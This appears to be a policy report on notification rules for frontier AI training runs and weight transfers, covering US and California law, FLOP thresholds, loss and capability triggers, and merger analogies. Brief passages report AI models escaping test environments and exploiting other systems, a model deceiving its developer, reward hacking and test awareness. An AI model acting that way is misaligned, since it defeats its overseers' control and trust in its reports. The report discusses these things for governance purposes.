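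### The American duty to report training runs, 2023 to 2025

The United States once required companies to report training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. It set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. They also had to report large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

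In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to tell it each quarter whether they had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have anything to report.

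This design was better for early warning than anything now in force in the United States. Six months' notice of a plan is far more useful than notice that a threshold has been crossed, and so few companies would have filed that the rule would have captured almost none unnecessarily. But companies could still have started training without waiting for permission, and the rule would have given the department no power to stop a run.

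The department never made the rule final. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the reporting duty rested on a presidential order rather than a statute of its own, another order was enough to end it. The duty lasted less than 15 months, too short to show how well companies would have complied with quarterly reporting.

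### Thirty days' access by agreement

In June 2026 the federal government returned to the subject with a voluntary scheme. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, deals mainly with cyber security and directs agencies to build classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

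Agencies also had 60 days to design a framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait longer.

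The order covers models based on their measured ability rather than their training compute, so it would include an efficient model with dangerous skills that a compute threshold could miss. But officials can only test a model once it exists, so the government has little or no say in how the developer trains it. A company would also struggle to predict whether its next model will be covered, because the tests are classified, although the order lets agencies share results with developers.

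The order expressly rules out a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The Congressional Research Service warns that gaps could appear if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't include every frontier company.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and it was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy weakens the scheme because a voluntary regime relies on companies to judge whether they should notify, and a new developer can't judge that without seeing the framework. To help companies make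 that judgement about mergers, Singapore's competition commission publishes the market shares that are likely to interest it.

### Voluntary in name only?

Events in June 2026 led several critics to conclude that companies could not really refuse. Days after the president signed the order, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted.

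The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues from these two cases that the order had in effect created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion, calling the framework "voluntary" in name only, though the two think tanks are usually on opposite sides of American politics.

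But the order creates no licence and could not have created one. The website Just Security points out that the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. Without either, the courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits. A developer that refused to take part would therefore have broken no rule.

This reading of the order is right, but it doesn't settle what companies can do in practice. A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months, so a developer that fought a restriction in court could win after the model had lost much of its value. It would still have to deal with the same officials over its next model. But two cases in one month are little evidence of a standing system. They show that the administration was willing to intervene, which it could do whether or not a developer had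 taken part in the framework.

In merger terms, the United States has a voluntary regime with an improvised call-in power. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the American interventions as case by case and without clear rules. The UK also combines voluntary filing with a call-in power, but British companies know the legal tests and deadlines, and they can appeal. The US order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that provides 30 days of access gets no certainty comparable to the safe harbour that CFIUS gives a foreign investment it has cleared.

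This also limits what anyone can learn from the scheme. If every large developer takes part, they may be responding to what happened to Fable 5, so their participation would not by itself show that voluntary notice works for AI.

### Proposals for stronger powers

California is considering powers that go well beyond its present law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) sets out recommendations from a state agency that consulted four outside experts. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now largely write their own. Companies would undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor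 without human input.

Testing during training would in practice require a developer to tell someone outside the company about a run before it ended. This could serve as notification if the tester had to inform the government. Two recent state laws provide some of what this would need, by setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and a public register of AI auditors.

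The shutdown power resembles an interim order in a merger case, but it couldn't reach copies of the weights that others already hold. The state would also need to learn of the emergency in time, so gaps in the current definition of an incident would matter more. Broader incident reporting, which is among the recommendations, could close those gaps. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

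Proposals in Congress focus on the period before a model's release. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft that covers transparency, assessment and security testing. The Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or make testing compulsory. A statute would settle the dispute over whether the present system is voluntary, because it would have to specify who must submit a model, how long the government has to examine it and what happens if the government finds a problem.

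### What is known about compliance

Very little evidence exists yet on whether developers comply. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, the federal framework is secret, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months. California's law, the oldest of the American ones, has applied only since January 2026.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies a way to check their claims. It calls the state's law a critical first step, partly because the law should produce evidence for later policies. It also concludes that California will need to get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

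From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't see which developers reported incidents. A low number could mean either that few incidents happened or that developers didn't report them.

A third explanation is that the law defines an incident narrowly. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. Many of these may have injured nobody, and the law would then require a report only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Comparing the state's total with a list of publicly known incidents would show roughly how many fall outside the reporting duty, but not how many the public never hears about.

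## Setting a reporting threshold for training runs

Two developers can reach different totals for the same model if the law doesn't specify which operations to count, even when the threshold is an exact number like the EU's 10^25 FLOP or the 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. Compute for pre-training alone is easy to add up, and most of the difficulty comes from counting the later stages.

### Two ways to count

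A developer that has settled on a design can work out the total from the size of the model and the amount of data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

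6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, in which case only the active ones count.

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but manages 40 per cent of that, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. The total is

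20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Both runs are above the EU's line and below the American one.

The two methods should agree for any given run, so an authority can use one to check the other. The hardware method is less precise because its result depends on how fast the chips actually run. In the example, the total would be 4.7 × 10^25 if the chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed and 7.8 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. The result also depends on the number format, because chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's LessWrong post, puts the difference at about two times on older chips and 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin generation.

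Nesov guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Claude Opus 4 models. After Anthropic published figures in December 2026, Nesov considered the possibility that the total was a quarter of that. An authority can use estimates like this to decide which developer to question, but they would be a poor basis for a fine.

### What belongs in the total

In reinforcement learning, the model may learn from only some of the attempts it generates. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a fifth of them. Generating them takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and learning takes 2.4 × 10^24, so a rule that counted only the learning would omit most of the computation. California's count includes reinforcement learning, as Rijo notes, but a rule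 should also specify whether computation spent on discarded attempts counts.

Reinforcement learning also has no natural end. A developer can keep adding tasks for months, so the compute total it reports before training is only a plan. The rule therefore needs to require developers to update the notice, for instance when the expected total rises by a quarter.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the recitals of the EU's AI Act count this compute toward the new model's training total. Adding the compute used to train the generating model would make little sense, because much of the public web now contains AI-generated text and no developer could trace it all. Asking developers to name the models they deliberately used to generate training data would be enough.

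Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one, is harder to deal with. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU's threshold, yet the model may pick up much of the ability of one that took 30 times as much compute. No sensible compute threshold would catch it. If the same developer trained both, the authority will already know about the large model. The gap arises when a company copies somebody else's model through its output. A rule could close it by requiring notice of any model that learns mainly from one above the threshold.

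A company may also download another firm's published weights and train them further. If the original 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP counts towards its total, the company is over the EU's threshold before it does any training, and so is everyone else who adapts the model. If only its own training counts, it can add 9 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning without notifying anyone. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for further training at a third of the original compute, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but any such fraction is a guess about how much extra training makes a different model.

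Finally, a developer could stay under the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^24 operations, saving the weights and starting a "new" run from them. To prevent this, the rule should add any training that starts from a saved model to the compute already used to produce that model. Australia's merger thresholds similarly add up three years of purchases. Counting this way also reduces paperwork. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 trained for longer, and if so, one notice with an update would have covered both.

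### How quickly a fixed line ages

Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. A developer might now stay at the frontier without a run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute is perhaps still the most important resource, but developers spend much of it on experiments and on producing data, so the total for one run has become a weaker sign of what the model can do.

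Outside estimates support this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, work that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years). California enacted its law in the autumn of 2025, so by the end of 2026 a developer could do with about 10^25 FLOP what took 10^26 when the governor signed it.

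The 15 months may be too short. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones, so a developer that cuts its compute by nine-tenths may lose part of the gain it expected. The direction is clear, but a statute should not specify a rate of six.

Whether the threshold should fall depends on what notice is for. An authority that wants to hear about models more capable than any yet built needs a threshold that stays close to the largest runs, since it has already examined older abilities. An authority that wants to hear about every model able to help with, say, a biological weapon has to lower its threshold as training such models takes less compute. Each reduction makes more developers file, until filing no longer helps the authority pick out the models it needs to examine.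 The 10^26 threshold now fails to serve even the first purpose, which is the easier one, because some of the models it misses advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

### The objection that 10^25 catches small developers

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, is the best-known opponent of the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he added on 30 November that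 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and argued that rich laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small rivals can.

Anthropic's figures, published four days later, weaken the comparison. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, they were within a factor of ten of the proposed line. Sacks may still be right about the largest runs. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 and that Anthropic's next big model, due to start training in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27.

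A run of 10^25 operations is also too expensive for a hobbyist. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, so Sacks has a point about who would be caught. But the cost of filing would be small by comparison. Australia's Treasury expected a simple merger notification to cost about A$68,000 to prepare, which would add well under 1 per cent to the cost of the run. An average merger filing, at €540,000, would add about 4 per cent.

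The fixed costs that worry Sacks come mostly from duties that follow once a model counts as frontier. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes one such duty in the Anthropic draft, which would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices. Hashim, unlike Sacks, criticizes the bill for making dangerous models too hard to block. A government can require only a short notice at 10^25 and impose the expensive duties at a higher threshold or only after the authority has done a review. It can also exempt developers below a certain size. Anthropic's call for a lower threshold for "large" developers implies such an exemption.

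This wouldn't fully answer Sacks, who objects to what will happen eventually. Training at 10^25 will get cheaper and start-ups will grow, so a legislature that adopts the lower threshold should expect to revisit it.

### How many filings each line would bring

Rijo reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, by June 2025. The first was GPT-4 in March 2023, so the average was about 15 a year, though the pace surely increased over the period. Far fewer models were above 10^26 FLOP. There seems to be no newer count, so the estimates below rest on assumptions.

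| Line | Assumption | Filings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 to 10 developers, each with one or two runs | 5 to 20 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 developers, each with two to four runs | 40 to 80 |

The figures for 10^26 are Belfield's from 2024 and may now be too high, since developers have found ways to do without such large runs. The figure of 20 developers in the lower row is a guess at the current number, up from 12 in mid-2025.

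The number of notices could depend as much on how models are counted as on where the threshold is set. Anthropic released at least seven models in 2026, among them Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and had three more in internal use. One company might file ten notices in a year if every model above the threshold needed its own, but three or four if related models could share one.

Even 80 filings would be a light load compared with the more than 400 that the ACCC received in the first six months of its new regime. If a 10^25 threshold captured too many training runs, it would therefore burden developers somewhat, but the authority would still have time to read each notice properly.

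### Other things a rule could count

No alternative to compute does better on both criteria that matter for early notice, which are whether a developer can know the measure's value before training and how easily the developer can manipulate that value.

| Trigger | Can the developer know before training? | How it could avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, within a margin | Distil, split the run or stop just short |
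| Revenue or spending | Yes, from its accounts | Train through a separate company |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, by extrapolating from smaller runs | Make the loss look worse |
| Capability tests | No | Test weakly or late |
| Total compute use | Yes, from budgets and chip orders | Relabel research, or rent through others |

California and New York already use annual revenue of $500 million to decide which developers are large. A company can look up its revenue, and an authority can check it. But an important company may have almost no sales, which is why GRAIL and Run:ai fell below European merger thresholds. A new AI laboratory can raise billions before it earns anything. Yearly spending on compute is a better measure of size, provided that the rule combines the spending of companies under common control and counts computing time that an investor supplies free. Size works better as a second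 condition than as the trigger for reporting, because a large company also trains many small models that don't need to be reported.

#### Pretraining loss

To measure pretraining loss, a tester runs the model on text it hasn't seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

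*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text, so developers could use perplexity, which measures this ability, to compare models and set shared standards. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that compute misses. For that reason, a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, considers it "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

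Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's test falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that pace, OpenAI would enter the range two to three months after the November model.

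Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below, as reported by 机器之心, show OpenAI's loss alongside each model's score on Anthropic's internal index, which combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
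| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability across three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had identical losses while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the companies measure loss on different data and that the capability tests used different settings. These differences matter less here because both comparisons are between models from the same company.

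Kaplan's next drawback is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. It could, for example, change the last phase of pre-training or train partly for another objective. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. They think auditors would notice anything so crude but might struggle to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

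The remaining drawback of a pre-training cap is that it would push developers towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because faulty rewards teach models to pursue high scores instead of doing the intended task. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, although the largest was the most aware of being tested.

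These are arguments against a limit. A duty to notify doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so a developer has much less reason to distort its training to avoid one, and Kaplan's worry about heavier reinforcement learning mostly doesn't apply. But a trigger based on loss would still miss gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A loss trigger set in 2023 at a level just better than GPT-4's could have missed most of OpenAI's reasoning models, which improved through later training.

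Loss figures from different companies aren't yet comparable either. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. Until someone does, a developer's loss forecast would be useful in a notice but a poor basis for deciding which developers have to send one.

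#### Capability tests

Tests of a model's capabilities come closest to measuring the danger a government cares about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a biological weapons test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model helps. Kaplan observes that a developer has some reason not to fake weakness on general tests, because it would have to make its product worse or lie.

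But nobody can run such a test before the model exists, and forecasts are a weak substitute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* contrasts pre-training performance, which improves with size in a well-understood way, with performance on specific tasks, which is much less predictable. Tests also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that developers could once cite scores as proof that a model was below a dangerous level, but that good models now score too high for this to work. A rule also can't simply require notice of any model "20 per cent more capable" than the last, because no existing measure has units that mean the same amount of improvement at every point on the scale, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*.

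Capability tests are therefore better suited to deciding what happens after notice, or to picking out a finished model that compute missed.

#### Total compute use

A developer could instead report its total computing and how much goes to training, experiments and serving customers. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed publishing such a breakdown, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee that work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues for giving the automation of research and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

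Developers can't easily evade a total by splitting a run, because the total still includes every part. Totals also include the experiments and data generation that Kaplan describes, which a count of a single run doesn't fully capture. But the authority can't tell from a total that a particular model is on the way. A developer could also report research computing as customer service, since the same chips do both. A quarterly total would work well alongside notices of individual runs, mainly as a check. If a company reports a large rise in training compute but no new run, the authority can ask why.

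### A clear line with exceptions in both directions

Laws tied to one stage of training become outdated quickly. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that frontier laws were written on the assumption that pre-training runs would keep growing, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found that reasoning models had driven faster progress. Pre-training then sped up again. Merger authorities have long used thresholds that correspond poorly to harm, and they usually keep the threshold simple and correct its mistakes case by case.

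For training runs, the simple part of the threshold would be planned compute, including the later stages. On present evidence, a reasonable choice is 10^25 FLOP for developers above a set size and 10^26 FLOP for everyone else. At the prices used earlier, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million, so a company planning one isn't small for this purpose.

The authority also needs a way to reach runs and models that fall below the threshold. It could have the power to require notice of a particular run or model, as the European Commission can designate a model, and it could publish the signs it looks for. These might include a forecast loss below that of any model yet notified, or heavy reinforcement learning on another firm's weights. The duty to notify should begin only when the authority asks, so that developers would not risk a fine for misjudging a vague test. The UK's share-of-supply test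 is tolerable for mergers for the same reason.

A notification waiver would exempt harmless runs above the threshold, such as one that repeats an earlier run on newer data. Australia's merger waivers typically take 12 or 13 business days. A wait that long would be expensive for a developer with idle chips, since 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each cost almost $1 million a day. The developer should be able to apply once it has a budget and a design, well before the chips are ready.

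Someone also has to update the threshold. American merger thresholds rise each year with the economy, so they need little attention. A compute threshold may have to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities, or rise to exempt developers who are no longer near the frontier, and this choice can't be made by formula. Requiring a decision on a fixed date each year, with published reasons, would make it harder to neglect the threshold the way British ministers neglected their list of sensitive AI businesses.

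Wherever the threshold is set, some developers will plan runs that end just below it, as some companies keep the value of their deals just below merger notification thresholds. The authority could require developers to keep a record of every run above half the threshold and to produce it on request. Keeping these records would take little work, and if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, for example, the authority could easily spot a cluster of runs at 9 × 10^24.

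## Covering transfers of model weights and other capabilities

A company can obtain a powerful model without training one, by licensing another developer's weights, buying that developer or hiring the people who built the model. If a notification rule covered only training runs, the authority would know who had built a model but not who else could run it.

### Six ways to pass on a model

| Act | Who could file | Is it a single event? | Can anyone undo it? |
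|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or licensing weights | Developer and recipient | Yes, when the file changes hands | Only if the recipient deletes every copy |
| Copying weights to a data centre abroad or a cloud partner | Developer | The first copy is, but later updates are routine | Yes, while the developer controls access |
| Publishing weights (open release) | Developer | Yes | No, once others have downloaded them |
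| Buying a developer | Buyer and seller | Yes | Partly, over months |
| Hiring a developer's team and licensing its model | Both companies | Roughly, since staff may move over several weeks | Barely, because people keep what they know |
| Distilling a model through its interface | The company training the copy | No, it takes a great many ordinary queries | No |

Whether anyone can undo a transfer depends mostly on who controls the copy. A developer that rents servers abroad and holds the only encryption keys can withdraw its model at any time. If the cloud company can read the file, the developer can only ask it to delete every copy. A rule should therefore cover any act that lets someone else run or modify the model without the developer's continuing cooperation. This would exclude the copying that developers constantly do between their own machines.

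Both parties to a licence should have to file, because the developer knows what the model can do and the recipient knows where it will run and who will have access to it.

Distillation fits a transfer rule badly because the original model's developer sees only questions from customers, some of whom may have given false names. The company making the copy knows what it is doing, so the notice of its own training run is a better place to catch distillation.

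A developer can't give advance notice of a theft, but the law can require it to report one within a few days of discovering it, even if nobody has been hurt. California's law requires a report only after someone has been hurt. A duty to report soon after discovery could also cover large-scale distillation that a developer has forbidden and then detects.

### How the CMA treated AI partnerships

Merger authorities have already had to decide whether some of these acts count as mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired almost all the staff of the chatbot developer Inflection and taken a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. Inflection remained a separate company.

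The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, a summary of the CMA's decision, explains that an enterprise means all or part of the activities of a business and needn't be a legal entity. The CMA asked whether what Microsoft acquired gave Inflection's activities some economic continuity. It found that the team had carried on with Inflection's product plans inside Microsoft. The CMA considered the team central to the business because AI technology goes out of date quickly without people to develop it. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might count as a merger even if the buyer acquired nothing else.

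The deal also had to meet the turnover or share-of-supply test. The CMA put the companies' combined share above 25 per cent, based on visits from the UK to chatbot websites in February 2024. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed at most five percentage points. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share because it considered that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019. Without ChatGPT, the CMA would probably not have reviewed the deal.

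The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and rivals could easily copy its features. Those are sensible reasons in a competition review, but a developer with few customers can still own a dangerous model, so an AI authority would need its own test. It would also need to act faster than the CMA, which cleared the deal in September, five and a half months after Microsoft announced the hiring.

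The other four partnerships that the CMA examined fell outside its powers.

| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA couldn't review it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | Alphabet had no material influence over Anthropic |
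| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft's level of control hadn't changed |

The OpenAI decision depended on the UK's three levels of control, which Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* lists as material influence, de facto control and legal control. A company that moves up a level can create a new merger. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and hadn't moved up to de facto control. The 2019 investment was far too old, so the CMA couldn't review the OpenAI partnership, even though Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had helped bring the Inflection deal within the CMA's reach.

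The CMA first invited comments on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and took 15 months to decide that it had no jurisdiction (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). A definition that takes over a year to apply would be of little use for transfers of weights.

### What a test of ownership misses

The CMA looked beyond shareholdings. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that the CMA considered Microsoft's role in governing OpenAI, its supply of computing power and its intellectual property rights. Weil notes that the Mistral case gave the CMA a chance to consider whether contracts, as well as shares, can confer influence.

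But all of this evidence was used to decide who controlled a business. A licence can let a company run a model without giving it any say over the model's developer. Suppose a developer licenses the same weights to 50 companies and stays independent of them all. Under merger law, this would probably not count as a merger, although 51 companies could now run the model and a thief could steal the weights from any of them.

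A notification rule for AI should therefore name the acts it covers, starting with delivery of the weights. Deals that combine hiring with a licence need separate treatment because the people may matter more than the weights. The rule could treat a licence and the hiring of, say, half of a developer's technical staff within a year as one act, as Australia adds up a company's purchases over three years. It would be better to leave out hiring on its own, because people are entitled to change jobs and an authority that reviewed their moves would burden employees more than developers.

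Companies have continued to combine hiring with licences. Google did so with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024 and with Windsurf, which makes coding software, in July 2025, the latter reportedly for $2.4 billion. Nvidia followed with the chip designer Groq that December, reportedly for about $20 billion. The size of these last two deals suggests that the arrangement is no longer a way to rescue struggling start-ups.

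### Meta's purchase of Manus

An outright purchase is easier for a government to see, and China has shown that it can undo one. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China but moved Manus to Singapore and laid off staff in China in the summer of 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

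Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the deal was announced, although Meta maintained that it complied with the law (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). China's economic planning agency then ordered Meta to reverse the purchase. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August, Manus announced it would operate independently again and delete data that some users had created since the purchase.

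So a government can reverse the purchase of an AI company more than seven months after completion, at least when the buyer has business interests to protect and the company's product is still recognisable. Meta's engineers presumably kept what they had learned about the agent in the meantime. The deal was international news from the start, so it is little evidence of whether China could have found a smaller one.

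A power to block capability transfers for safety can equally be used for industrial policy. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the order blocking the deal as part of an effort to stop American firms acquiring Chinese talent and intellectual property.

### American export controls

Many governments already require notice before certain technology leaves the country. An export licence application works like a merger filing under a suspensory rule, because the exporter must describe the transfer and wait for an answer.

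In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended this system to model weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. In May, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so nobody learned how well companies would have complied.

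The exemption for weaker closed models had a sensible purpose, because controlling a model's weights achieves little if foreigners can download a better model. But it also meant that one developer could free many closed models from control by publishing the weights of a strong enough model. Governments therefore have good reason to want notice of an open release, but the rule didn't require it.

No general rule on weights seems to have replaced it, but the department has intervened in particular cases. Its June 2026 ban on foreign access to Claude Fable 5 also covered another new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top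 AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

This improvised call-in had the effect of an interim order. It worked only because the weights were still on servers that Anthropic controlled.

A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for shipments to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries, unless the recipient is a qualifying business headquartered in the United States, in which case they need only report the shipment. A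 rule on weights could similarly require a report for transfers to trusted recipients and a licence for the rest.

### China's draft list

China has gone further towards a general duty to notify. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it plans to prohibit or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting restricted technologies, such as AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, would require a licence.

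The government didn't wait for the final list before asking for information. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce ministry's announcement, has required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of publication, including exports already under way. They must register before they do any of the following:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license it for use abroad
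- let its owner or actual controller become a foreign entity
- make any other export that the ministry has told them to register

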